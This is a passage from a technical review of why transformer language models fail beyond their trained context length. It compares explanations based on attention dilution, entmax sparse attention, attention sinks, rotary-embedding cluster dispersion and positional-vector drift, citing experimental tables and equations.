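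Estimates of $\Lambda$ from the attention scores alone were consistent with these results. They gave powers of about 2.3 and 1.75 for Qwen at the two lengths, where the best tested powers were 2.5 and 2, and powers between 0.5 and 0.7 for the small GPT. This is decent evidence that the scores determine the right temperature, but weaker evidence for any particular power, because $\log n$ increases by only 15 percent between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens and many other curves would fit equally well. The best power for Qwen also changed when the length doubled, which a fixed law would not predict. The Qwen estimates come from only four books and five papers. Hayase and Karakida take the scores as given, so their theory cannot yet predict the right temperature from a model's design.

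### Different heads need different temperatures

Under each of these laws, the scores grow with the same power of $\log n$ in every head, which is probably a mistake. Scalable-Softmax lets each head learn its own multiplier, but not its own power. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens individual heads of Llama 3 8B effectively attend to, using $1/\sum_i a_i^2$. Like $e^H$, this equals $n$ for uniform attention and 1 when a single token gets all the weight. One head in the first layer attended to a few hundred tokens, and the number grew roughly in proportion to the input length, while a head in layer 29 attended to one or two tokens however long the input was.

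Dilution doesn't affect the second head, and it may not harm the first if that head's job is to summarise the text. Wang and colleagues prove, for simplified heads, that a head retrieving one token must sharpen its attention as the text grows, while a head collecting information from the whole text must widen its attention. A rise in average entropy is therefore evidence of damage only if the heads that need focus are among those losing it.

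Their method learns separate rotary frequencies and a separate length-dependent temperature for each head. On a frozen Llama 3 8B, with only 100 books for tuning, it raised the average RULER score at 64,000 tokens to 51.9, compared with 12.8 for YaRN. Most of that gain may not come from temperature. In an ablation on the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, YaRN scored 11.5 at 64,000 tokens. Learning only the temperatures while keeping YaRN's angles raised this to 13.1, learning only the frequencies lowered it to 10.0, and learning both raised it to 15.8. The effect of each change seems to depend on the other, though with scores this low the differences may not be reliable.

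Using the same fixed logarithmic temperature for every attention head slightly increased the loss even within the trained length. A 430-million-parameter model trained from scratch this way had a loss of 2.687, compared with 2.683 without any length-dependent temperature. Learning a separate temperature for each head lowered the loss to 2.663.

### Measured entropy past the trained length

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling*, measured attention entropy in a model with a trained length of 4,096 tokens. Entropy rose markedly once the input passed that length. It fell back towards normal when they applied position interpolation, which divides every position index by a constant to return the rotary angles to their trained range.

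This result counts partly against the dispersion account. Interpolation does not remove any tokens or change the temperature, so if it lowers entropy, the rotary angles must have caused at least part of the rise. Going from 4,096 to 5,120 tokens also raises the maximum possible entropy by only 0.22. High entropy past the trained length may therefore result largely from wrong attention scores. Wang and colleagues plot the entropies without listing values, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the angles caused.

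Entropy was also lower in the middle layers than in the first and last. The researchers suspect that the middle layers are therefore more sensitive to a rise, and gave those layers slightly stronger interpolation. Perplexity for Llama 2 7B on books fell from 7.31 to 7.08 at 5,000 tokens and from 10.41 to 10.28 at 8,000. These gains fit the suspicion but are too small to establish it. The paper's text and figure caption also contradict each other on whether entropy first rises or first falls as interpolation gets stronger, so this evidence is unclear.

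NoPE models allow a cleaner test because they have no angles that could affect the result. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* links the failure of its NoPE model to attention that loses its focus on longer inputs. Tuning only the temperature of each head substantially extended the length the model could handle, which is the best evidence that dispersion can cause failure by itself.

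But adjusting the temperature does not always make NoPE work on longer inputs. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small NoPE models on sequences of up to 64 tokens to output the class of the token two places back. Accuracy fell from 99.9 percent to 83 percent at 128 tokens and 51 percent at 256. Models that multiplied their scores by a learned multiple of $\log n$ did no better, at 81 and 47 percent. The attention maps show that the models had learned to focus on the tokens just before the current one, and that this focus spread out unevenly on longer inputs, which may explain the failure. A NoPE model has to infer position from its own attention patterns, so dispersion may make its position information less accurate as well as weaken retrieval, and multiplying all scores by one factor may not correct this.

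### Gradual dilution and abrupt failure

The main difficulty for this account is that dilution is slow. If the added tokens have scores similar to those already present, doubling the text doubles the softmax denominator, which at most halves each existing weight. In the example, the relevant token's weight falls from 0.84 at 4,096 tokens to 0.73 at 8,192, and barely changes in the first hundred tokens past the trained length. By contrast, the perplexity of Dong and colleagues' rotary model rose from about 10 to over 1,000 when its input doubled.

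The dilution formula also has no term for the trained length. In the example, the weight falls from 0.91 to 0.84 between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and a model trained at 4,096 tokens is exposed to that drop in every full-length text. The model can learn to compensate during training, and the small GPT model did sharpen its attention at later positions when it could. This compensation might become insufficient beyond the trained length, but that should cause a gradual decline rather than a sudden one.

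Two experiments with rotary models separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the angles more directly. Han and colleagues used a mask to limit how many tokens each query could attend to, and the loss still exploded. Dynamic NTK changed only the angles, not the number of tokens, and Dong and colleagues' model recovered. So dispersion seems unable to explain the sudden collapse of rotary models.

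Small losses from dilution could compound across layers, since each layer computes its queries and keys from hidden states that earlier layers have already diluted. Some such effect may be needed to explain why Dong and colleagues' NoPE variant also collapsed within one doubling. But the compounding would have to be very strong to turn a factor of two into a hundredfold rise in perplexity, and it would also have to leave the dynamic NTK model almost unharmed.

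Dispersion is better at explaining the slower decline that remains when angles are not the problem, including the rising loss in Han and colleagues' model with capped distances. It may also contribute to missed facts in long inputs that fit within the trained length.

### Replacing softmax with sparse attention

If dispersion is the problem, a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero should remove it. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) offer some theoretical support for this in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They prove that an idealised attention model handles longer inputs if each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. In their synthetic tasks, models handled extra length better when predictions depended on fewer tokens. The proof also assumes locality, roughly that the relevant tokens lie close together,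 unless the position labels are arranged to suit the task, so even in theory sparse dependence is not enough without a way of handling position.

Vasylenko and colleagues tested a sparse replacement called $\alpha$-entmax, which computes

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha-1)z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

The bracket with a plus sign turns negative numbers into zero, and the threshold $\tau$ is whatever value makes the weights sum to one. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the value they used, a single token whose score is at least 2 above all the others gets the entire weight, however many other tokens there are. The relevant token in the earlier example would have a weight of 1 at every length.

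They trained language models with 420 million parameters on 2,048-token texts, combining four attention functions with different position methods. The table gives the percentage of planted sentences that each model retrieved in a simple needle test. "Log scaling" is Scalable-Softmax. "Adaptive entmax" adds a temperature that each head learns to adjust to the text's length and content. In the last column, half the heads use ALiBi and half have no position encoding.

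| Attention function | RoPE, 4K tokens | RoPE with a larger base, 16K tokens | ALiBi and NoPE heads, 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0 | 75.6 | 0.8 |
| Softmax with log scaling | 0.0 | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Entmax | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive entmax | 0.0 | 94.0 | 97.4 |

With ordinary RoPE, all four functions failed completely at twice the trained length. Even a model that can ignore every irrelevant token fails if unfamiliar angles make the scores wrong, because it concentrates on the wrong tokens. This agrees with the other evidence that dispersion does not cause rotary models to fail just past their trained length.

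With the RoPE base raised from 10,000 to 500,000, the softmax model found three quarters of the sentences at 16,000 tokens, and the models using the other functions found nearly all of them. Dispersion thus seems to account for much of the remaining errors once the angles were less of a problem. The comparison is less clear on a harder version of the test, where the larger base reduced the softmax model's score to zero even at 1,000 tokens, evidently because it also did damage within the trained length. Entmax still scored 65 percent at 4,000 tokens and 32 percent at 8,000.

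The models with ALiBi and NoPE heads show the kind of decline that dispersion predicts, at least in perplexity. With softmax, perplexity on arXiv papers improved from 17.1 at 2,000 tokens to 12.5 at 8,000, then worsened slightly to 12.7 at 16,000. With adaptive entmax, it kept improving, to 10.0. Retrieval accuracy with softmax fell much faster, from 94 percent at 4,000 tokens to 11 percent at 8,000. This is steeper than dilution in a single head would suggest, but only complete answers count as correct in a retrieval test, so a small loss of attention weight can turn a success into a failure.

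Sparsity alone did little to improve long-range retrieval in these models. Plain entmax scored 1.2 percent at 16,000 tokens, about as badly as softmax, while log scaling reached 75.2 percent with every token still receiving some weight. Vasylenko and colleagues suggest that entmax with a fixed temperature concentrates attention on too few tokens. The range of scores tends to widen as texts get longer, so the threshold cuts off more tokens, including some the model needs.

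A copying task supports this explanation. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models with the same mix of ALiBi and NoPE heads to copy sequences of up to 64 tokens, then tested them at 4,096 tokens. The models with softmax copied 85.5 percent of the sequences correctly, while those with plain entmax copied none. The models with adaptive entmax copied 86.6 percent by learning to spread attention more widely in every head as the input grew.

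## The view that attention sinks stop working

Dilution harms heads that need to attend to a particular token. Often no token is relevant to a head, but softmax still makes its attention weights sum to one. Most trained models put the unneeded weight on an attention sink, usually the first token, which adds little to the hidden state. On this view, sinks lose that weight beyond the trained length, and heads that should add almost nothing start mixing irrelevant tokens into the hidden states.

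### Why the first token becomes the sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted to run models on endless text with limited memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, they report that Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book when it could attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. When they replaced four of those tokens with the first four tokens of the book, perplexity fell to 5.40. Using line breaks instead of the book's first four tokens gave 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly mattered.

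The attention maps suggest why. Above the second layer, every head in Llama 2 7B attends heavily to the first token. If a head gives that token 80 percent of its weight and the token is removed, softmax multiplies every other weight by five, so the head adds five times as much of the other tokens' values. Xiao and colleagues think the earliest tokens become sinks because almost every later token can attend to them, which makes them the easiest to train for that role.

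Models vary a lot in how much they depend on their sinks. In the table, each model attends to a fixed number of tokens (4,096 for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the others), and the columns show its perplexity when none, one or four of those tokens come from the start of the text.

| Model | None | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
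| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

MPT-7B uses ALiBi, so reliance on sinks is not peculiar to rotary models.

Xiao and colleagues suspected that some models use several sinks because their training texts had no consistent first token, so they trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra learned token at the start of every text. Keeping that one token was enough to reach a perplexity of 18.01, but the model came to depend on it. Without the token, perplexity was 1,235, compared with 27.87 for an ordinary model that had lost its first tokens.

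They also trained a model whose softmax has an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one. If the fixed sum were the only reason for sinks, this model shouldn't need its first tokens, but its perplexity was 29,214 without them and 18.01 with four. The fixed sum may therefore not be the whole explanation, though the extra 1 may also be too small to absorb much weight when other scores are high.

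Gu and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, also attribute sinks to softmax's normalisation. They describe the sink's key as a kind of bias that stores surplus attention and carries no information. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Attention heads average information across tokens, and if every head did this in every layer, the tokens' hidden states would become indistinguishable. A head that attends to a sink leaves the hidden state nearly unchanged.

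### Massive activations at the sink

Sink tokens have hidden states in which a few coordinates are extremely large. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a coordinate a massive activation if its size is over 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 coordinates per layer, of which at most four are massive. These occur in two fixed dimensions of the hidden state, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and persist until the last few layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that heavy attention to the first token begins at about the same layer.

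These values barely depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values to zero, the model's perplexity became infinite. When they replaced the values with their averages, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. The model evidently requires these values but uses them as constants.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how such values produce a sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, this pushes its hidden state towards a direction $s$ to which one feed-forward block responds very strongly. In a few coordinates, that block's output is roughly

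$$\lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised hidden state and $\lambda$ is very large. Almost any token has this effect in first place. In the seven models they tested, over 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations there.

The residual stream then carries the huge values through the middle layers. Before each attention block, the model divides the hidden state by its size. A few coordinates make up nearly all of that size, so the others shrink to almost nothing and the result is nearly the same vector whatever the token was. The sink therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and attention heads can learn queries that match it.

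Because of the causal mask, the first token's hidden state doesn't depend on the length of the text. Length alone therefore can't push its massive activations or its key before rotation out of distribution. If the sink fails on long inputs, the cause must be the rotation, the later tokens' queries, or competition from other keys.

### Models without sinks

Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one feature at a time. They used Gu and colleagues' sink ratio to measure how common sinks were across heads.

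| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Gate computed from the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation greatly reduced the massive activations but barely changed the sinks, while the gate reduced both. The gate multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so a head can contribute almost nothing regardless of where it attends. The sinks remained when the gate was fixed instead of depending on the hidden state, which suggests that heads use sinks to adjust how much they contribute at each token.

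In the last experiment, the model was never trained to predict tokens with little text before them, and far fewer sinks formed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads that specialise in nearby text, by letting them ignore everything further back. So a transformer can predict well without sinks, but one that has learned to use them may need them.

### Keys and queries in opposed clusters

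*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes step by step how a sink could fail on long inputs. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct and checked their findings on Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B.

Wertheimer and colleagues found that, before rotation, all the keys in a head point in roughly the same direction, and so do all the queries. The two clusters lie on different sides of the origin, so the average product of a query and a key is slightly negative.

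The first token's key has a much smaller norm than the others, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. Ordinary keys have negative scores, so the sink gets more attention than they do even if its key doesn't point towards the query. A key that matches the query is at an angle of about 90 degrees or less to it, which raises its score to the sink's level or above. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so this works as well as giving matches high scores and everything else zero.

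A token with an enormous hidden state can have a tiny key because normalisation removes the hidden state's size before the model computes the key, and the learned key matrix can then map the normalised vector to a short one.

An attention sink can lose most of its weight if the scores of even a few other tokens rise. If the sink scores 0 and the other tokens score −10, the sink gets 73 percent of the weight at 8,192 tokens. If 1 percent of the other tokens then rise to a score of 2, the sink's share falls to 0.2 percent. A failing sink could therefore explain an abrupt collapse, which gradual dilution can't.

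### How rotation disperses the clusters

Keys that pointed the same way before rotation point in different directions afterward, because each is at a different position. Within the trained length, this loosens the clusters somewhat, but it also makes the average product of queries and keys more negative. Wertheimer and colleagues think the models learn to position the clusters so that rotation pushes them further apart. Past the trained length (8,000 tokens for Llama 3 and Gemma, 2,000 for OLMo), the average product starts to rise and the clusters begin to overlap. In a two-dimensional projection of one head in layer 21 of Llama 3, the clusters are no longer separated at 64,000 tokens.

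A projection shows only two of the head's 128 dimensions, so they also measured the stable rank of the clusters. Stack a head's keys as the rows of a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$, which measure how far the points extend from the origin along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. The stable rank is

$$\mathrm{srank}(X) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

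The stable rank of the keys is 1 if they all lie along a single line through the origin and $d$ if they extend equally in every direction. In Llama 3, the main direction accounts for over 75 percent of the sum of squares on average before rotation, so the stable rank is about 1.3.

Their theorem describes what rotation does to this number as the text gets very long. It assumes that $X$ has rank one before rotation, meaning that every key is a multiple $u_j v$ of a single unit vector $v$. Let $\alpha_k$ be the length of the part of $v$ that lies in rotary pair $k$. Then

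$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathrm{srank}(\text{rotated } X)}{\mathrm{srank}(X)} = \frac{2}{\max_k \alpha_k^2},$$

which always lies between 2 and $d$.

In the proof, the sum of squares in the numerator stays the same because rotation doesn't change the length of any key. The denominator shrinks because, over many positions, each pair points in every direction of its plane equally often, which splits its share $\alpha_k^2$ evenly between two directions. If $v$ lies entirely in one pair, the keys spread around a circle and the stable rank doubles. If $v$ is spread equally over all the pairs, the keys extend equally in all $d$ directions.

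Real keys only roughly satisfy the rank-one assumption, since the main direction's share ranges from about half to nearly all, depending on the head. The theorem also assumes that key lengths don't vary too much from token to token. A bigger limitation is that it describes an infinitely long text and has no term for the trained length. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to make a full turn, so a cluster whose direction lay mostly in that pair would hardly disperse by 64,000 tokens. Determining whether the clusters disperse soon enough to matter therefore requires measurements.

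Attention sinks apparently do stop working in Llama 3. The largest singular value shrinks gradually up to 4,000 tokens and faster beyond 8,000, and the average stable rank of the keys rises with length. The first token's share of attention varies without a clear decline up to 8,000 tokens, then drops sharply and decays towards zero. Over the same range, the highest product between a query and any key keeps rising, as the account predicts.

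This view calls for caution partly because the decline concerns only the first token. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) examined 410-million-parameter models trained with 8,000-token contexts, and its results suggest that sinks are less confined to the first token in longer texts. Some of the weight the first token loses may therefore shift to other sinks, such as punctuation, and this shift would do less harm.

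### Massive values in queries and keys

Massive values are unusually large coordinates in queries and keys, whereas massive activations occur in the hidden states of a few tokens. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin and colleagues (2025) found massive values mostly in the slow rotary pairs and not in the value vectors. Disrupting the massive values badly damaged performance on tasks that depend on information in the input, such as finding a planted number, but harmed recall of facts stored in the weights much less.

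In an informal experiment in 2026, one researcher asked whether massive values still matter without RoPE. The researcher compared Llama 2 7B with a version that Gelberg and colleagues had briefly retrained after removing RoPE, and counted a coordinate as massive if its size, taken over a whole text, exceeded five times the average. On ten short texts, the version without RoPE had 39 percent fewer massive values in its queries and 11 percent fewer in its keys. The count for value vectors hardly changed.

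Setting the massive values to zero raised perplexity from 1.30 to 1,508 in the original model, but only from 1.49 to 22.7 in the version without RoPE. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect on either. In a retrieval test with 20 trials, a milder disruption reduced the original model's accuracy from 100 percent to zero and left the version without RoPE at 60 percent.

The gap in perplexity is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain because the version without RoPE had also received extra training and had fewer massive values to zero. The starting perplexity of 1.30 is extremely low for Llama 2 7B, perhaps because the texts included passages from famous novels that the model had nearly memorised. These results come from one model and a few short texts, so they are not direct evidence about inputs beyond the trained length.

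The finding may still be relevant to sinks. If a head's keys form a tight cluster away from the origin, some of their coordinates have to be large and similar across tokens, and the massive values could be these coordinates. Such coordinates would work well in slow pairs, which rotate so little within the trained length that the cluster stays together. Zeroing the massive values might then damage a rotary model partly by destroying its sink. This link is a guess, because the experiment didn't measure attention to the first token.

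### Is sink loss the cause of the failure or a symptom?

Wertheimer and colleagues attribute the loss of the sink to rotation, so their view is more a proposal for how unseen angles do damage than a rival to the angle account. It is unclear how much of the damage comes from losing the sink. The sink's share of attention falls because other tokens' scores rise, and those higher scores also interfere with heads that retrieve information. Measurements of attention alone can't separate the two effects.

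The measurements "with" and "without" RoPE come from the same run of an ordinary rotary model, with the queries and keys recorded just after rotation for "with" and just before it for "without". Before rotation, the clusters stay tight at every length, and the first token's share of attention, calculated from the unrotated vectors, stays roughly constant.

This is good evidence that rotation disperses the clusters. Queries and keys are computed from the hidden states, so if a large drift in the hidden states had dispersed them, the effect should have been visible before rotation too. The comparison also counts against simple dilution of the sink, since the number of tokens grew in both cases. But no attention block used the unrotated scores, so the comparison doesn't show that a model running without rotation would keep its sink or predict well. Wertheimer and colleagues avoided running the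 model that way because switching off rotation in a trained model would itself cause errors in every layer.

Xiao and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence that losing a sink can be enough to ruin a model. When they dropped the first tokens, they kept every distance and the number of visible tokens within the trained range, and Llama 2 still collapsed. But Pythia and Falcon, which also use rotary position embeddings, got only moderately worse, so losing the sink probably can't explain a collapse in those two by itself.

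The success of Xiao and colleagues' method, StreamingLLM, is weaker evidence about the cause. It keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones, and perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens. But it also renumbers positions within the window, so the sink, the rotary angles and the number of tokens all stay within their trained range. The model can't use anything that has left the window, so the method doesn't extend its effective context. Keeping the sink available isn't enough to keep perplexity stable, since perplexity still rose past the trained length when the models could attend to every token, including the first ones.

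Han and colleagues' mask comes closer to isolating the sink. With the mask alone, the original LLaMA's loss exploded even though the only keys at unseen distances were those of the first few tokens, which are the likely sinks. Rotating the sink too far may therefore be enough to disable it. This differs somewhat from the failure that Wertheimer and colleagues describe. If the sink's key were so short that its dot product with any query was near zero, rotating it further would change very little, and the other keys were all at familiar distances.

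The result fits better with the geometry that Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose. In the sink heads they describe, the sink's key lies closer to the queries than the other keys do, and extra rotation could turn it away from the queries. Their evidence includes a two-dimensional plot of one such head in a different model, so each description could be right for different heads or models.

In models without rotary angles, attention sinks would have to fail by some other mechanism. In MPT-7B, which uses ALiBi, the penalty on the first token grows with distance and could eventually make its score too low for it to act as a sink. In a NoPE model, a sink could lose weight as more tokens share the attention, but it would do so as gradually as any other token, unless changes in the hidden states also altered the scores.

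If sink loss is the main problem, models that never relied on sinks should perform better on long inputs. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that they do in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Their gate works like the one in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiment, and it cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. They trained models with and without the gate on contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, then used YaRN to extend the context to 128,000 tokens without further training.

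| RULER score | 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 128,000 tokens, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 79.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| Gated attention | 79.8 | 72.9 | 58.8 |

After YaRN, the gated model led the ordinary one by 35 points at 32,000 tokens, a length on which both had trained, and by 27 points at 128,000. This suggests that the ordinary model did worse mainly because its rotary frequencies changed, not because the inputs were longer. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt poorly to such changes, which would fit the view that sinks depend on a precise arrangement of rotated queries and keys. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of how sinks affect longer inputs, and the gate also improves the model in other ways, so the gain may not come entirely from removing sinks. They also report no scores beyond 32,000 tokens without YaRN,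 which would have tested more directly whether a model without sinks still works at rotary angles outside its training.

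## The view that the positional part of hidden states drifts

The first three accounts (unseen rotary angles, diluted attention and lost sinks) concern what happens inside an attention block. The fourth is that, beyond the trained length, the part of the hidden states that depends on a token's position drifts to values that later layers cannot handle.

### Separating position from content

To isolate the positional part, Dong and colleagues ran 32,000 texts of equal length through each model and averaged the hidden states at each position. Averaging cancels most of what is particular to any one text. For text $s$, layer $l$ and token $t$, with $N$ texts:

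$$p_{l,t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} h^s_{l,t}, \qquad c^s_{l,t} = h^s_{l,t} - p_{l,t}$$

The average $p_{l,t}$ is the positional vector, and they call the remainder $c^s_{l,t}$ the semantic vector. They then split the positional vector into its mean over the trained length $C$ and an offset from that mean, the positional basis:

$$u_l = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{t'=1}^{C} p_{l,t'}, \qquad m_{l,t} = p_{l,t} - u_l$$

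Every hidden state is therefore the sum $u + m + c$.

For example, suppose two texts have the two-coordinate hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 3) at position 10, and (5, 1) and (3, 3) at position 20. Averaging over the texts gives the positional vectors, (2, 2) at position 10 and (4, 2) at position 20. Subtracting their mean, (3, 2), gives the positional basis, (−1, 0) at position 10 and (1, 0) at position 20. Subtracting the positional vector from each hidden state leaves a remainder that represents the content, which is (1, −1) for the first text and (−1, 1) for the second at both positions. Moving from position 10 to position 20 therefore adds (2, 0) to each text's hidden state without changing its content.

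Song and Zhong (2023) introduced the method in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* and also measured the size of the positional part. They subtracted the overall mean, then divided the largest singular value of the positional part by that of the hidden states. On web text, the ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2, an older model that adds a learned vector for each position to the embeddings. For Llama 2, which uses rotary embeddings, it was between 0.07 and 0.21, depending on the type of text. Even a positional part this small can cause large errors if it drifts and later layers rely on it.

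### How models build up positional vectors

The way position gets into hidden states is easiest to see in models without positional encodings (NoPE models). *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) found that a probe could estimate a token's absolute position from such a model's hidden states, and that the first few layers supply this information.

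*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* shows by construction how one layer could encode position. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. A head that attends equally to all visible tokens then outputs $1/t$ at position $t$, and later layers can recover $t$ from that.

This signal changes very slowly far into a text, falling by only 0.000026 between positions 1,900 and 2,000. To tell those positions apart, a model must greatly amplify the difference. Between positions 2,048 and 4,096 the signal falls by 0.00024, about nine times as much, and the same amplification could produce values far outside the trained range. It is a guess that trained models work this way, but it would explain how a slowly changing signal could cause a sudden failure. For NoPE models that fail to copy longer sequences, *TRA* (2025) proposes the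 simpler explanation that the start token's signal becomes too diluted to convey position.

Dong and colleagues show that positional vectors can also form without a distinctive start token, provided heads give some tokens more weight than others. Suppose each token's value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a head gives a token with value 1 three times the weight of a token with value 0. The first token's output is its own value, which averages 0.5. The second token's output averages 0.625, because the 1 gets more weight when the two values differ. The average rises to 0.67 and 0.69 for the next two tokens and approaches 0.75. With equal weights, it would be 0.5 at every position.

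The measured positional vectors follow this pattern. After the first layer, roughly the first four tokens have clearly distinct positional vectors, while those of later tokens are nearly alike. By layer 7, the vectors differ across all positions. Dong and colleagues suspected that later tokens get their positional information from the first four, so they deleted parts of those four tokens' value vectors and recomputed the positional vectors of all tokens after position 256. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and recomputed vectors, and the perplexity.

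| Deleted from the values of the first four tokens | RoPE: similarity | RoPE: perplexity | NoPE: similarity | NoPE: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6.06 | 1 | 7.56 |
| Whole value vector | 0.84 | 11.98 | −0.16 | over 1,000 |
| Positional vector | 0.85 | 12.28 | −0.18 | over 1,000 |
| Positional basis only | 0.17 | over 1,000 | −0.18 | over 1,000 |
| Semantic vector | 1.00 | 6.63 | 1.00 | 8.20 |

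Deleting the positional basis of tokens 4 to 256 instead had little effect on the rotary model, with a similarity of 0.99 and a perplexity of 6.11. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens anchor the positional vectors of all the others.

The NoPE results support this view well. The rotary results are harder to interpret, because deleting only the positional basis did far more damage than deleting the whole value vector, which also removes the positional basis. Attention sinks may be the reason. A sink adds little to other tokens, so its value vector is probably close to zero, which means its positional basis roughly cancels the mean $u$. Deleting only the basis would give the sink an ordinary value vector, and every head that attends heavily to the sink would then add that vector to later tokens. If so, the collapse shows that the rotary model needs a sink with a small value vector,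 and is weaker evidence about where the model gets its positional information. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B, where deleting the whole value vectors raised perplexity from 6.74 to 16.27 and deleting only the positional basis raised it to over 1,000.

### Drift past the trained length

Dong and colleagues then ran six model variants, all trained at 2,048 tokens, on texts of 8,192 tokens. For positions after 2,048, they looked for the most similar positional vector within the trained length. In the two variants that kept a stable perplexity, the later positional vectors stayed close to earlier ones. In the other four, the positional vectors changed quickly after position 2,048 and the predictions failed.

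A correlation across six models is weak evidence for a cause, but comparing two of the variants is more informative. Both are NoPE models in which each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. Perplexity stayed stable with a window of 80 tokens, but with a window of 512 it rose from 12.86 at a length of 2,048 tokens to 713.51 at 4,096.

The difference probably comes from how far the influence of the start of the text can spread, which is at most one window per layer. TinyLlama has 22 layers, so with a window of 80 this influence reaches about 1,760 positions. All tokens beyond that have the same positional vector, which already occurred in training. With a window of 512, the influence could reach more than 11,000 positions, so tokens after position 2,048 can acquire positional vectors that never occurred in training.

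The other three accounts do not easily explain why the 512-token model fails. It has no rotary angles. No token attends to more than 512 others, so attention doesn't become more diluted after position 2,048. The first token leaves the window at position 513, well within the trained length. Position 3,000 differs from position 1,500 in the influence of the start of the text, which reaches these tokens only through the hidden states of the tokens in between. Dong and colleagues don't make this argument, and it rests on a few small models, but it is probably the best evidence in their paper that changes in hidden states can start the failure.

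They also tested larger models and a second NoPE model, which they trained from scratch rather than from a rotary checkpoint. Yi-9B is an open rotary model from the company 01.AI.

| | Llama 3 8B | Yi-9B | NoPE from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained length | 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Perplexity at the trained length | 6.74 | 7.08 | 11.75 |
| Perplexity at twice that length | over 1,000 | 102.58 | 351.49 |
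| Similarity of positional vectors at twice that length | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the first tokens, within the trained length | 0.467 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Attention to the first tokens, from 1.5 to 2 times that length | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.0006 |

Positional vectors drifted in all three models, but the amount of drift does not predict how much performance degrades. Yi-9B had the lowest cosine similarity, which indicates the most drift, but the lowest perplexity past its trained length. Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of vectors, and models may differ in how much they rely on the positional part, so the values may not be comparable between models.

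The NoPE model is also evidence that attention sinks can fail without rotary angles. Its attention to the first tokens fell by a factor of nearly 300. Doubling the number of competing tokens explains only a small part of the drop, so the attention scores must have changed. Scores in a NoPE model depend only on the hidden states, so the hidden states must have changed first.

### Replacing the drifted vectors

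If drift causes the failure, putting the positional vectors back into their trained range should help. Dong and colleagues did this at a single layer of their NoPE model. They stretched the positional vectors from the trained length over a longer text by linear interpolation, so that with a ratio of 2 the vector for position 1,000 moves to roughly position 2,000. Then they swapped these stretched vectors $\hat p$ for the drifted ones:

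$$\hat h_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - p_{l,t} + \alpha\,\hat p_{l,t}$$

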